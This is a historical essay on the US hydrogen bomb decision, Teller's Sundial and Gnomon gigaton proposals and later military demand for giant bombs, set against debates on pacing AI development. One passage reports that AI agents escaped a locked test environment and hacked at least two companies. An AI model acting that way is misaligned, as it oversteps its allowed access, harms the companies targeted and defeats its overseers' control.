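On November 9 the AEC commissioners opposed the Super by three votes to two. Strauss, McMahon, Compton and the Joint Chiefs pressed Truman to overrule them, and he appointed a committee of Acheson, Defense Secretary Louis Johnson, and AEC chairman David Lilienthal, who opposed the bomb. By late January the other two commissioners who had voted no were wavering. On January 31, 1950, the committee recommended going ahead at least as far as a test, though Lilienthal was reluctant. Truman approved in a seven-minute meeting. He announced that the AEC would "continue its work" on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb.

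The next day Truman learned that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, had spied for the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer doubted that Fuchs could have given away anything useful about the Super, since so little was known about it. But the fear that Fuchs had done so helped persuade Truman to approve preparations for production on March 10, before anyone knew whether the bomb could work.

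Truman had barred officials and scientific advisers from discussing the subject in public, and several opponents blamed secrecy for their defeat. Polls only partly support that view. Americans approved of the announcement by 73 percent to 18. They were almost evenly divided in January on whether to seek international control before proceeding. By March, 68 percent wanted to try, though more than three-fifths expected the attempt to fail. An open debate might have won more consideration for Fermi and Rabi's proposal, but it probably would not have led to unconditional renunciation. Galison and Bernstein consider the decision virtually inevitable, given Truman's own inclinations, his worries about Congress and the public, and his trust in Acheson.

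### A design that did not work

Both sides had been arguing about a bomb that could not have been built. In Teller's original design, a fission bomb would ignite a mass of deuterium, another form of hydrogen, which would go on burning by itself. Deuterium needs a temperature of hundreds of millions of degrees to fuse, and in this design it would have lost heat too quickly. Adding tritium lowered that temperature, but in 1950 estimates of how much the bomb needed rose sharply. By early summer the reactors to make it were expected to cost a quarter of a billion dollars, more than the Joint Chiefs had allowed for settling the whole question. In November Gordon Dean, the new chairman of the AEC, told Congress that one hydrogen bomb might use up the resources for 100 or 150 ordinary ones, compared with DuBridge's figure of eight. Calculations by Fermi and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam also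 suggested that the reaction would die out even if it started.

The solution came early in 1951, when Ulam brought Teller an idea that Teller combined with his own work. In a secret report of March 9, they proposed using X-rays from a fission bomb to compress the fusion fuel to a very high density instead of simply heating it. This became the basis of the 10-megaton device that the United States tested in November 1952.

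The new design also won over some opponents. According to Teller, Oppenheimer supported it warmly at a meeting in Princeton in June 1951. Oppenheimer said in 1954 that when you see something "technically sweet" you go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only after you have succeeded. This is hard to reconcile with his testimony that feasibility had not been the reason for his opposition. He also insisted, in an exchange printed in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, that the opposition could never have been "unqualified and permanent," although he had signed a statement that the Super should never be produced. He was answering questions at a hearing on his loyalty, after which the AEC withdrew his security clearance, so he had reason to make his earlier opposition sound milder. But his conduct in 1951 suggests that technical doubt had made his moral position easier to hold.

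Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos during the war, changed course in a way more consistent with his earlier position. Even as an opponent of the hydrogen bomb, he had said he would help if the Soviets might get it first. He refused to join the project in 1949 after a long talk with the physicist Victor Weisskopf about what would be left of the world after a war with such bombs. After the Korean War began in June 1950, he agreed to consult, hoping the Super would prove impossible, and he joined fully when the new design made it likely to work.

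### Would the Soviets have held back?

During the GAC meeting, Oppenheimer told Alvarez over lunch that if the United States did not build the Super, the Soviets would not either. Even if he was wrong, restraint might not have been dangerous, because the United States might have been safe starting late.

Herbert York, a physicist and Livermore's first director, argued in his 1976 book *The Advisors* that the United States could safely have waited to develop the hydrogen bomb. He considered a bad case in which the Soviet program advanced just as it actually did, with a test on August 12, 1953, of a bomb of about 400 kilotons that drew partly on fusion, and a test on November 22, 1955, of a true hydrogen bomb at 1.6 megatons. The Americans would have detected the first test and started their own program then. York believed they would have had a hydrogen bomb soon enough after the Soviets to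 preserve the nuclear balance. Meanwhile, they had a large stockpile of atomic bombs and had tested a 500-kiloton fission bomb in 1952. He also thought the Soviets would probably have moved more slowly without an American program to spur them.

The actual American program took 33 months from Truman's order to its first test. At the same speed, a program begun in August 1953 would have reached that point around May 1956, six months after the Soviets. But the 1952 device was an experimental apparatus, not a usable weapon. The Americans tested deliverable bombs of that size in the spring of 1954, 49 months after the order. With the same delay, a program begun in August 1953 would have tested them around September 1957. Only the Soviets would have had hydrogen bombs, though just a few, for almost two years. York's case for safety therefore depends heavily on whether atomic bombs could have deterred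 them during that time, as the GAC had thought.

Andrei Sakharov, who had begun work on the Soviet hydrogen bomb in 1948, wrote in his *Memoirs* (1990) that nothing could have dissuaded Stalin and Lavrenti Beria, the police chief who ran the nuclear program, from building it. He wrote that they already understood what the weapon could do, and would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness and tried to exploit it. Sakharov was 28 when Truman made his decision and had no part in Stalin's. But he knew firsthand that the Soviet work had started before Truman's order, which is good evidence that the order did not cause it.

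York and Sakharov can both be right. Sakharov's account undermines both the majority's hope of leading by example and Oppenheimer's forecast. It weakens Fermi and Rabi's proposal much less, because they wanted a pledge whose violation would show up in a test. If Stalin had signed and cheated, the United States would probably have found out in August 1953 and been in the position York describes. The majority were also too optimistic about timing. They doubted that the Soviets would produce a Super within a decade, and it took six years. Lawrence and Alvarez were wrong in the other direction, warning that the Soviets might be ahead.

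### AI companies ask for a slower pace

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier." A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two companies (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). A copy of the list of signatories from July 28 has 1,134 entries, nearly a quarter of them anonymous (akrolsmir, *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). By August 4, there were more than 1,300 signatories (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, 2026). Senior executives had signed too (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

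The signatories asked for much less than the GAC had. In their statement, reprinted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, they did not ask anyone to slow down now. They warned that automated AI research could advance faster than people can understand or control the resulting systems, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of slowing it. Their reason was that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. This is the prisoner's dilemma in the Axios headline. Each company may prefer that all slow down, but it gains by continuing whatever the others do. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, which required little of them while the means of slowing down did not exist.

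Anthropic's Dario Amodei went further on September 12, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. He proposed outside evaluators with permanent access to each company, then common standards and limits among companies in democratic countries, and finally coordination with authoritarian states. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, but did not want a slowdown that let China overtake the United States. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support.

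Trump said no, on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins." Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, compares the dispute to the one between Oppenheimer and Truman. The comparison holds in one respect, since both presidents put competition with a rival above the warnings of people who knew the technology. But Trump was answering Amodei's call for a slowdown, not the employees' narrower request for tools. Other American politicians were more receptive. Gottheimer supported the employees' statement, and according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, lawmakers in New York, Illinois and California asked the companies to negotiate a common framework for pacing that outsiders could verify.

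Amodei also differs from the GAC's majority on substance. He shares the GAC's alarm about the technology but accepts much of the strategic argument that defeated its members. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, quotes Amodei's November essay, in which Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable," partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first. That was Strauss's main premise in 1949. Lifland's own plan is closer to Fermi and Rabi's. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, try hard to reach an agreement with China, and resume only if that fails. However, Fermi and Rabi could count on detecting a test explosion from far away, while a secret training run gives off no such signal.

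The largest difference is who asked for restraint. The GAC advised a single government about a project that the government owned and had barely started. Its members would not have lost customers if the AEC had followed their advice. Today's signatories work for rival companies that continue to build the systems they warn about. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* noted that Amodei's essay appeared while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. This gives critics a reason to suspect the companies' motives. But a company that asks for limits on itself may also give up revenue, so commercial interest alone does not show that the request is insincere.

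It also limits the effect of a president's refusal. Truman could order the AEC to build the Super, and his order ended the GAC's proposal. Trump's refusal leaves the companies free to slow down if they can agree among themselves, although Amodei says some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support.

The employees could also refuse to do the work, as some physicists did in 1950. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, complained that the coolness of Oppenheimer, Bethe and others toward the hydrogen bomb was hurting his recruiting. Richard Feynman turned down a plea from his former teacher John Wheeler, who found the shortage of theorists "terrifying." The program went ahead anyway, and two people who had stayed came up with the idea that saved it.

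## Project Sundial: the 10,000-megaton bomb proposed in 1954

Edward Teller had helped find the idea that made the hydrogen bomb possible, and he soon wanted a much larger bomb. In July 1954 he told the General Advisory Committee that his laboratory at Livermore was working on two new designs. Gnomon would yield 1,000 megatons, and Sundial 10,000. The largest bomb the United States had tested by then, Castle Bravo, had yielded 15 megatons.

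Sundial is relevant to AI because a working bomb would have endangered the country that built it, and some people fear the same of superintelligence. But nobody built Sundial, and it is poorly documented. Most of what Teller told the committee is still classified, and popular accounts mix documented facts with later guesswork.

The design relied on the ability of a hydrogen bomb's fusion stage to set off another, larger stage, which means a designer can in principle keep adding stages. Gnomon was to be the stage that set off Sundial. A gnomon is the part of a sundial that casts the shadow.

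### The meeting of July 1954

The committee met from July 12 to 15, first at the Sandia weapons laboratory in Albuquerque and then at Los Alamos. According to the minutes of the General Advisory Committee (1954), the members spent most of the first three days listening to briefings by Sandia, Los Alamos and Livermore. They heard the results of Operation Castle, the hydrogen bomb tests that the United States had held in the Pacific that spring. The designers of one test, Castle Bravo, had expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15. Fallout had been heavy enough to give a potentially lethal dose of more than 400 roentgens over 5,000 to 6,000 square miles, an area about the size of Connecticut.

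Castle had gone badly for Livermore. Its one hydrogen bomb in the series was a dud, presumably the device in the committee's table of results that yielded 0.13 megatons instead of the expected 1 to 4. A second Livermore design, based on the same principle, was never tested. Wellerstein writes that the AEC cancelled the test, and according to the minutes, Livermore itself had asked for a cancellation. The committee's discussion of the laboratory is indexed under "Difficulties with Livermore Program."

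Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, told the committee that the country did not know what weapons it wanted and was trying to be able to build anything. He thought this approach was "no longer relevant or appropriate" and that the armed forces should settle on exact specifications, with the laboratories producing those weapons in quantity. He thought there was little left to do with large bombs. If the laboratories could routinely make a 3-megaton warhead that was easy to deliver, he saw no need for more. He wanted any new variety to come in small battlefield weapons.

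Teller also wanted small weapons, but he raised "the possibility of much bigger bangs" and described Gnomon and Sundial.

The committee discussed his proposal after he had left. James Fisk of Bell Laboratories was willing to endorse Livermore's work on small weapons, but he worried about the 10,000-megaton device and wondered how much of Livermore's effort was going into it. The idea had shocked Walter Whitman, a chemical engineer at MIT, who said that such a bomb would contaminate the earth. Isidor Rabi, who now chaired the committee, called the talk of it "an advertising stunt, and not to be taken too seriously."

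All three were civilians. Officers from the Military Liaison Committee attended the laboratories' briefings and probably heard Teller too, but the shock recorded in the minutes came from scientific advisers and doesn't show what the Air Force thought about gigaton weapons.

### What Livermore did afterward

Rabi was not a neutral judge, since he reportedly said the world would have been better without Teller. Historians have had trouble deciding whether he was right to call the proposal an advertising stunt. In 2012, a scientist who had known Teller well told Wellerstein he did not doubt that Teller had been serious about the bomb, at least "until the next enthusiasm took over." Wellerstein thought Rabi might therefore have had a point, because Teller would drop the idea if nobody encouraged him.

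By 2021 Wellerstein had obtained some of Livermore's reports and concluded that Rabi was wrong. The laboratory had written at least 40 reports on Gnomon by March 1955 and planned to test a prototype during Operation Redwing, a 1956 test series in the Pacific, though the test never took place. This is good evidence that Livermore took Gnomon seriously, but Rabi may still have read Teller's performance in July 1954 correctly, since a laboratory can advertise a project and also work on it.

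It is unclear how far the work went. A December 1955 memo called "Tsunami Problem" mentions a projected 60-megaton test, four times the yield of Castle Bravo. This may have been a test of the Gnomon prototype, though at only 6 percent of the yield Teller had described for Gnomon. The memo's title suggests that people involved in the test were worried about side effects. The evidence for work on Sundial itself is weaker. Teller said that Livermore was working on it, but Wellerstein is confident only that work on Gnomon continued.

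Censorship explains much of the uncertainty. Wellerstein requested the records in November 2012, and three years later the government released six documents from Livermore with large parts removed. Little was left in the Gnomon reports except dates and numbers. He appealed, arguing that it was "incredibly unlikely" that every word was still secret. According to the Department of Energy's *In the Matter of Alex Wellerstein* (2016), an official reviewed the missing passages, found that they concerned nuclear weapons design, and kept them classified. Because a statute forbids the release of such information, the department could not consider whether releasing it would serve the public interest.

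Even the names Gnomon and Sundial are known only by luck. Different officials censored different copies of the 1954 minutes, and only the copy in the researcher Chuck Hansen's papers shows the names. *The possibility of bigger bangs* (Wellerstein, 2021) describes comparing such copies and following code names from file to file. This method can show that a project existed, but rarely why anyone wanted it.

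### A race between two American laboratories

Livermore's competitor was Los Alamos, which had designed every American hydrogen bomb that worked. No foreign country was competing to build a bomb of this size. The largest Soviet explosion up to then had been about half a megaton, a thirtieth of Castle Bravo.

Bradbury's advice suited his own laboratory, Los Alamos. If the government chose its specifications and ordered proven weapons in quantity, most of the orders would go to the laboratory with proven designs, and Livermore, a newcomer with a failed test, would have little to do. Teller's proposal suited Livermore because it opened a field in which Los Alamos had no lead. When two organizations depend on the same sponsor, the weaker one gains by promising something the stronger one is not doing, and the promise can be more dangerous than anything the sponsor asked for. The armed forces'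 guidance at the time divided hydrogen bombs into four weight classes, from 50,000 pounds down to 3,000 or 4,000, and the laboratories were working to make them lighter.

This explanation fits the timing well, but Teller's own interests also explain a good deal. He had been obsessed with the hydrogen bomb since 1942, ten years before Livermore opened. In October 1944 James Conant, who later opposed the Super, reported from Los Alamos that such a weapon might yield 100 megatons, so physicists were already thinking about enormous bombs when Los Alamos had no rival at home. Wellerstein leans toward ambition as Teller's motive, rather than a real belief that the bomb would make anyone safer, though he also suspects that Teller was stung by the failure at Castle. The two explanations are compatible, since Teller supplied the idea and Livermore's weak position gave him a reason to present it to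 the committee that summer.

Wellerstein's request also covered TAV, a Los Alamos project from the same years. If TAV was another giant bomb, rivalry between the two laboratories may have pushed both toward higher yields. This is a guess, because Los Alamos found no documents about TAV.

Talk of giant bombs that nobody had built may also have influenced Soviet weapons designers. They later claimed that speculation about gigaton bombs in the foreign press in May 1960 had partly inspired the Tsar Bomba, which they tested the next year. Those press reports came six years after Teller's secret briefing and may have had nothing to do with it.

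American AI companies compete with each other as well as with China, so the same incentive exists among them. A company that has fallen behind may try to attract investors and researchers with a more ambitious goal, regardless of what China does. But it faces different restraints than Livermore did. Livermore could write reports on its own, but it needed the AEC's money and a Pacific test site to go further, so the AEC could have ended the project by refusing either. An AI company can turn to other investors if one refuses, and its customers may pay for the more ambitious product.

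### Record and legend

Sundial reached a much wider public in 2024 through an animated video. In the popular version, Teller meant the bomb as the ultimate deterrent. The United States would keep it at home and destroy the world if anyone attacked, and its existence would make continuing the arms race pointless. No released document gives this as Teller's reason, and the evidence for it is a story about something else. It could still be true, since most of his testimony is secret.

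The physicist Robert Serber recalled that during the war Teller kept a list of imaginary weapons on a blackboard in his Los Alamos office, with a delivery method for each. Beside the largest he had written "Backyard," because a bomb that would probably kill everyone on Earth did not need to be delivered anywhere. The list was about ten years older than Sundial, and it sounds like a joke among physicists. It shows that Teller had thought about a weapon that would kill its owner, but not that he planned to deter the Soviets with one or that the largest bomb on the board had anything to do with the 1954 design.

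Popular accounts also say that Livermore planned to test Sundial in 1956. The planned test was of a prototype of Gnomon.

The figures that usually accompany the story are later estimates, and none of them comes from Teller:

| Popular figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Weight of at least 2,000 tons | Sundial's yield divided by the energy per kilogram of the most efficient later weapons |
| Fireball up to 50 km across | A formula for ordinary nuclear explosions, extended far beyond them |
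| Fires out to 400 km | A 1963 study of an explosion high above the ground |
| Earthquake of magnitude 9 | A conversion of explosive energy into magnitude |
| Global cooling of 10°C | Research on the smoke from a large nuclear war |

The weight estimate is the least doubtful of these because it rests on what designers achieved. But it assumes that a 1954 bomb would have been as efficient as much later ones, so the real device might have been heavier. The earthquake estimate is more doubtful, since an explosion in the open puts only a small part of its energy into the ground. Wellerstein warns that many of the usual rules for scaling up damage fail for gigaton bombs, because the explosion in effect blows a hole in the atmosphere.

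Accounts differ on how far away the bomb could start fires. Wellerstein cites a 1963 Stanford Research Institute report that a 10,000-megaton bomb exploding 45 kilometers up could start fires across an area 800 kilometers wide, about the size of France. The sources behind the popular version also give a radius of 400 kilometers. But they cite the same report for fires 550 kilometers from an explosion 50 kilometers up, which would make the area 1,100 kilometers wide and nearly twice as large. The small difference in height probably doesn't explain this. More likely, the two accounts rely on different readings of the report's graphs or different thresholds for starting a fire.

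A more serious problem is that both figures are for a bomb exploded high in the air, but the popular version applies them to one in a backyard. If the bomb exploded on the ground, the curve of the Earth and the thick lower atmosphere would block some of the heat, while the explosion would throw up far more radioactive debris. To have the effects described in the study, Sundial would have needed a rocket able to lift thousands of tons.

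Whitman objected to Sundial in 1954 because of the contamination it would cause. If half of the bomb's energy had come from fission, as is plausible for a bomb of that time, its fission yield would have been 5,000 megatons. All atmospheric nuclear tests together released about 217 megatons of fission energy, so Sundial would have produced about 23 times as much fallout material. That would have been a disaster for the United States wherever the bomb went off, though it would not necessarily have killed everyone on Earth.

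The proposal for a single 10,000-megaton bomb shocked the nuclear program's advisers, and Sundial was rejected, but the program soon produced more than that yield in smaller bombs. Wellerstein puts the American stockpile at about 20,000 megatons at its peak in 1960, spread over thousands of weapons.

### Is superintelligence like Sundial?

Experts and officials often compare the first nuclear weapons with superintelligence, according to the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*. No one seems to have published a comparison with Sundial in particular. In *Facing AI Doom*, Shapira interviews Michael Ellsberg, who puts the probability of doom from AI at 99 percent. They discuss the nuclear "doomsday machine" that Ellsberg's father, Daniel, wrote about, and compare mutual assured destruction with the risk from superintelligence.

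One could use Sundial to argue against racing China to build a superintelligence. A state that fears a rival usually has some reason to get a new weapon first. But Sundial would have poisoned its owner as well as the enemy, so a Soviet Sundial would have been no reason to build an American one. Likewise, if nobody can control a superintelligence, it will be as dangerous to the country that builds it as to any other, and the possibility of China building one would be no reason for the United States to do so.

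The argument holds if its premise about control is true, but people disagree about that premise. Someone who shares Ellsberg's estimate will think that superintelligence is like Sundial and that winning the race is worthless, while someone who expects the builders to keep control will think it is more like an ordinary hydrogen bomb, which was terrible but gave its owner power. The comparison clarifies this disagreement but gives neither side new evidence.

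Sundial would also have caused harm in a different way. It would have contaminated the earth by working as its designers intended, whereas the main fear about superintelligence is that it will not do what its builders intend. Whitman needed no experiment to see Sundial's danger, because he had just heard what 15 megatons had done in the Pacific and Teller was proposing more than 600 times as much. There is no comparable calculation for whether a future AI system will obey. AI developers can therefore admit the danger and still believe that their own team will avoid it, but nobody could have hoped to make a working Sundial safe. For the same reason, the natural conclusion about Sundial was that it should never be built, while for an uncontrolled AI it may be to wait until someone knows how to control it.

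Even an obedient superintelligence could endanger its builder. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) considers a state that gains a "strategic monopoly" on power through AI and could do as it liked with its rivals. Rival leaders who saw this coming might take preventive action, so the builder could be attacked because its project was succeeding. As with Sundial, the system would work as intended, but the danger would come from frightened rivals. Sundial would have harmed its owner even if no rival had responded, so an ordinary weapon that threatens to upset the balance of power is a better model for this danger.

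The owner of a Sundial could also have tried to benefit from the threat alone, as in the popular deterrence story, and the world would have been safe as long as nobody set the bomb off. A superintelligence is useful only while it is running, so if it is the kind that escapes control, its owner can't get the benefit without the danger. In this respect, the argument against building such a superintelligence is stronger than the argument against building Sundial.

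Superintelligence, however, has benefits that Sundial never had. Quillette's *Creators and Destroyers of Worlds* (2026) argues that giving it up would lead to deaths that greater problem-solving ability would prevent. It cites a trial in which a Microsoft system diagnosed diseases correctly 85 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for clinicians. The trial is evidence for the value of existing medical AI, which a country could use without building a superintelligence, but the general point is sound. The United States lost almost nothing by rejecting Sundial, since it had other bombs. Rejecting superintelligence might mean giving up cures and wealth, so people will demand much stronger proof of danger before they agree to it.

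Sundial is more useful as evidence that people will work on something that could destroy them. Teller proposed the bomb, his colleagues wrote dozens of reports on the stage meant to set it off, and they planned a test after the government's advisers had reacted with alarm. People can evidently begin such a project when the dangerous result is years away and the next step is only a report or a prototype. But the work at Livermore stopped far short of a finished bomb, and the documents that might explain why are still secret, so nobody outside the government can say whether fear of the result was a reason.

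## When the military did and did not want bigger bombs

On October 30, 1961, the Soviet Union exploded a 50-megaton hydrogen bomb, later named Tsar Bomba, over Novaya Zemlya in the Arctic. It remains the most powerful weapon ever tested. The White House responded that the United States had looked into such weapons years before and had concluded that they "would not provide an essential military capability." The standard explanation became that the United States never built a bomb that large because its armed forces had no use for one.

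According to declassified records that Wellerstein has collected, parts of the American military wanted bombs of 50 megatons and more both before and after the Soviet test, and most of the resistance came from civilians. This casts doubt on the explanation, which would offer some comfort about AI if it were right, because it suggests that the people who buy and use a dangerous technology might refuse it on their own once it becomes too dangerous to be useful.

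### Strategic Air Command asks for 60 megatons

In 1957 General Thomas Power, the head of SAC, made a 60-megaton bomb his command's top priority. It would have been four times as powerful as Castle Bravo, the largest American test. SAC wanted it to destroy cities and break open bunkers deep underground. The United States was building such a bunker itself, inside a mountain at Raven Rock, to keep the government running through a nuclear war.

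Thomas Murray, an AEC commissioner, appealed directly to President Eisenhower, asking whether the country needed so powerful a weapon and whether it was consistent with a moral law that requires "moderate and discriminate use of force." At Eisenhower's order, the Pentagon and the AEC studied the question and concluded that developing the bomb was probably "not appropriate," mainly because they expected bad publicity at home and abroad. They rejected Murray's moral argument because they saw no moral difference between using a very large weapon and any other weapon of mass destruction. Senator McMahon had made much the same argument for the hydrogen bomb in 1949.

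An objection based on publicity is weak evidence that the bomb was useless, and SAC rejected it and kept pushing for the bomb. SAC expected a test in the 1958 Pacific series, but Eisenhower capped those tests at 15 megatons, which ruled out testing the bomb at full yield. Livermore's scientists assured SAC that they could supply it without a test, in either a 25,000-pound version yielding 60 megatons or a 22,000-pound version yielding 45. Work on such weapons seems to have stopped when the United States and the Soviet Union suspended testing at the end of 1958.

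SAC did get a very large bomb in these years, the Mark 41. It yielded about 25 megatons, roughly 1,700 times as much as the Hiroshima bomb, and a B-52 bomber could carry two. Wellerstein notes that the United States built some 500 of them. Eisenhower's government was willing to supply enormous bombs but disagreed with SAC about how large they should be.

### The Air Force considers 1,000 megatons

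Early in 1958, a few months after Sputnik, the Air Force's chief of staff asked the AEC to study whether it could build weapons of between 100 and 1,000 megatons. Wellerstein found the outcome in a once-secret Air Force history. Air Force headquarters staff concluded that using a 1,000-megaton weapon "might be feasible but not desirable." Its lethal radioactivity might spread beyond the enemy's borders, and it might be impractical even to test. In April 1959 the Air Force Council postponed taking a position.

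This is the best evidence that a military user can find a weapon too big. The objection to the bomb was that the attacker could not confine its harm to the enemy, the same problem that had led Walter Whitman to object to Teller's 10,000-megaton proposal in 1954. The staff had no moral objection on record, and the bomb would certainly have destroyed its target.

Wellerstein comments that these weapons were "too large for even the Eisenhower-era Air Force." That is fair for 1,000 megatons but overstated for the lower end of the range. The finding he quotes concerns only the largest bomb, and SAC had wanted 60 megatons the year before the inquiry began. The Council also waited rather than rejecting anything, and it lost little by waiting because testing was suspended.

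### How talk of giant bombs reached the Soviet designers

The Soviet Union had also begun work on a giant bomb and given it up. In late 1955 Avraamiy Zavenyagin, a minister in charge of the nuclear program, proposed enlarging the country's new hydrogen bomb to a yield of tens of megatons. Engineers had the weapon ready by the fall of 1956. It weighed about 25 tons, and they had to weld the front of its case from 1,520 pieces. Officials postponed the test because the scientists could not predict how far the blast would reach or where the fallout would go. Zavenyagin died at the end of that year, and after the government decided in 1958 to dismantle the bomb, only the casing remained.

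In May 1960, speculation in the Western press about gigaton bombs then helped revive the idea. Victor Adamski, one of the Soviet designers, recalled that Andrei Sakharov and others immediately tried to work out whether the reports were plausible, and in doing so came up with the scheme they later used for the Tsar Bomba. They at first planned a smaller experiment, but then they came across the old casing, and its size apparently inspired them to attempt a full-scale test.

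On July 10, 1961, Khrushchev told the weapons scientists that he would resume testing. When one of them proposed a 100-megaton bomb, he seized on the idea and said it should "hang over the capitalists like a sword of Damocles." He was confronting the West over Berlin, and he had only a handful of missiles that could reach the United States. A record explosion would make his country look stronger than it was. The scientists finished the bomb in four months. Sakharov had them replace the uranium in its last stage with lead, which halved the yield to 50 megatons. Only about 3 percent of the energy came from fission, so the test produced far less fallout than the full design would have.

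The newspapers can't have given Soviet designers the idea of a giant bomb. In February 1956, more than four years before the articles appeared, Sakharov and two colleagues had given officials the parameters of a 150-megaton bomb and suggested that it could be enlarged to a gigaton. At most, the articles prompted the designers to return to the idea and do the calculations, so that they had a scheme ready when Khrushchev wanted something spectacular. Even that would be a striking effect, since the articles were speculation about weapons that no country possessed, but it is uncertain because the designers wrote their accounts long afterward.

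Soviet talk had a similar effect in the United States. Soon after Khrushchev first raised the possibility of a 100-megaton test, Lieutenant General Austin Betts of the AEC asked Los Alamos and Livermore what it would take to build an American version, and he had rough estimates within a week. On October 18, 1961, twelve days before the Soviet explosion, AEC chairman Glenn Seaborg told President Kennedy that the country could have such a weapon in six months to a year if he gave it the highest priority. Around the same time, a group at Livermore recommended reconsidering bombs of 50 to 1,000 megatons.

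Early in 1962, a scientist at Sandia, the laboratory that engineered the non-nuclear parts of American bombs, wrote to his colleagues that the military would like to have a few of these weapons "even though no known targets justify such weapons." He was only one observer, and he was being dry, but if he was right, some officers wanted the bomb mainly because the Soviets had one.

### Why several smaller bombs destroy more

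American scientists who called a 100-megaton bomb too big to be practical had a good argument. Blast radius grows only with the cube root of the yield, because the energy spreads through a volume. A 10-megaton bomb exploded at the best height does medium damage out to 9.4 miles. The cube root of 10 is about 2.15, so a 100-megaton bomb does the same damage out to about 20.3 miles.

Wellerstein writes that the larger explosion is only a little more than twice as damaging. This is true of the radius, but the damaged area of a city grows with the square of the radius, or about 4.6 times, while the bomb's weight grows roughly tenfold. The table shows the effect of dividing 100 megatons among bombs of different sizes. The 1-megaton radius and all the areas follow from Wellerstein's two radii and the cube-root rule.

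| 100 megatons divided into | Radius of medium damage per bomb | Total area | Compared with one bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bomb of 100 megatons | 20.3 miles | about 1,300 square miles | 1 |
| 10 bombs of 10 megatons | 9.4 miles | about 2,800 square miles | 2.2 |
| 100 bombs of 1 megaton | 4.4 miles | about 6,000 square miles | 4.6 |

Dividing a fixed yield among *n* equal bombs multiplies the total damaged area by the cube root of *n*, if the areas damaged by each bomb do not overlap. The smaller bombs can also hit different cities, so less of their power falls on empty countryside.

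The rule about weight is much rougher than the rule about blast. In October 1961 Seaborg estimated that a 50-megaton bomb would weigh 20,000 to 25,000 pounds and a 100-megaton bomb about 30,000. By those figures, doubling the yield would increase the weight by 20 to 50 percent but the damaged area by 59 percent, so the bigger bomb would do more damage per pound. But nobody had built either weapon, and by April 1963 his estimate for the easiest 50-megaton bomb had risen to 35,000 pounds. That bomb would have been about the largest a B-52's bomb bay could hold. A B-52 could already carry two 25-megaton bombs, which together would damage 26 percent more area than the single 50-megaton bomb.

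Heat follows a different rule. The flash spreads over the surface of a growing sphere, so in perfectly clear air the distance at which it can start fires grows with the square root of the yield, and the area grows in direct proportion to the yield. Under those conditions, a country that wanted to burn cities would gain nothing by dividing the yield among several bombs. In practice, haze absorbs some of the heat and the curve of the Earth blocks some of it, so the real relation lies between the square-root and cube-root rules. Fallout doesn't follow the cube-root rule either, because the total amount of radioactive material depends on how much of the energy comes from fission, regardless of the number of bombs.

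Deep bunkers are another exception. Destroying a shelter inside a mountain takes one explosion strong enough to reach it. Ten weaker ones spread over the surrounding country would damage a large area of the surface but leave the shelter intact. SAC had been making this argument since the 1950s.

The blast rule does not hold for gigaton bombs. It gives a medium-damage radius of 94 miles for Teller's proposed 10,000-megaton bomb. But blast needs air, and about nine-tenths of the atmosphere lies within ten miles of the ground, so much of the energy would escape upward. The cube-root argument against bigger bombs is strongest for blast damage to cities at yields of up to about 100 megatons.

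### The requirement of 1963

The Pentagon knew this argument and still asked for the bomb. In December 1962 Seaborg told Defense Secretary Robert McNamara that the AEC could develop one if ordered, but that it would take more effort than any of its previous weapons. In March 1963, sixteen months after the White House had dismissed the Tsar Bomba as militarily inessential, McNamara set a formal military requirement for a "very high-yield" weapon, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed. Officials used the term loosely for bombs of roughly 50 megatons and up. McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, explained that they wanted the highest-yield bomb that a B-52 could carry and that could be developed without more nuclear tests.

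Seaborg seemed less eager. He insisted that the president would have to decide, and warned that the first bomb would not be ready before 1966. In May, William Foster, who was trying to negotiate arms control with the Soviets, cautioned him that the studies would damage the American position if they became public. A treaty then banned tests in the atmosphere in 1963. Engineers could not contain such a large explosion underground, so the country had to choose between keeping the treaty and testing a giant bomb.

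McNamara defended the treaty before Congress and said the United States had "no great interest" in very high yields. General Curtis LeMay, by then Air Force chief of staff, told Kennedy that he wanted a 100-megaton bomb but would accept the AEC's assurance that it could develop a 50-megaton one without testing. In April 1964, the Defense Department still maintained in secret that such weapons were "significantly superior" against very hard targets such as deep bunkers. Sandia kept two oversized test casings for a decade in case the Soviets broke the treaty and atmospheric testing resumed.

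McNamara's two positions are hard to reconcile. He made the public statement to win votes for a treaty he wanted, so the secret requirement is probably better evidence of what the Pentagon thought. But the Pentagon could issue a requirement without funding it. In June 1964 McGeorge Bundy, a White House adviser, pointed out to President Johnson that the Defense Department had set aside no money for the expensive tests of these bombs' effects. The military wanted the weapon, but perhaps not enough to give up other things for it.

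Military interest in giant bombs faded later in the 1960s, when missiles that could carry several warheads to separate targets became the core of the arsenal. Wellerstein reports that both countries had also studied 100-megaton warheads for missiles and dropped the idea, although the Soviets did deploy a missile warhead of up to 25 megatons. Usefulness did matter in the end, but the armed forces gave up the giant bomb because they had a more efficient way to destroy the same cities, not because they had decided it would destroy too much.

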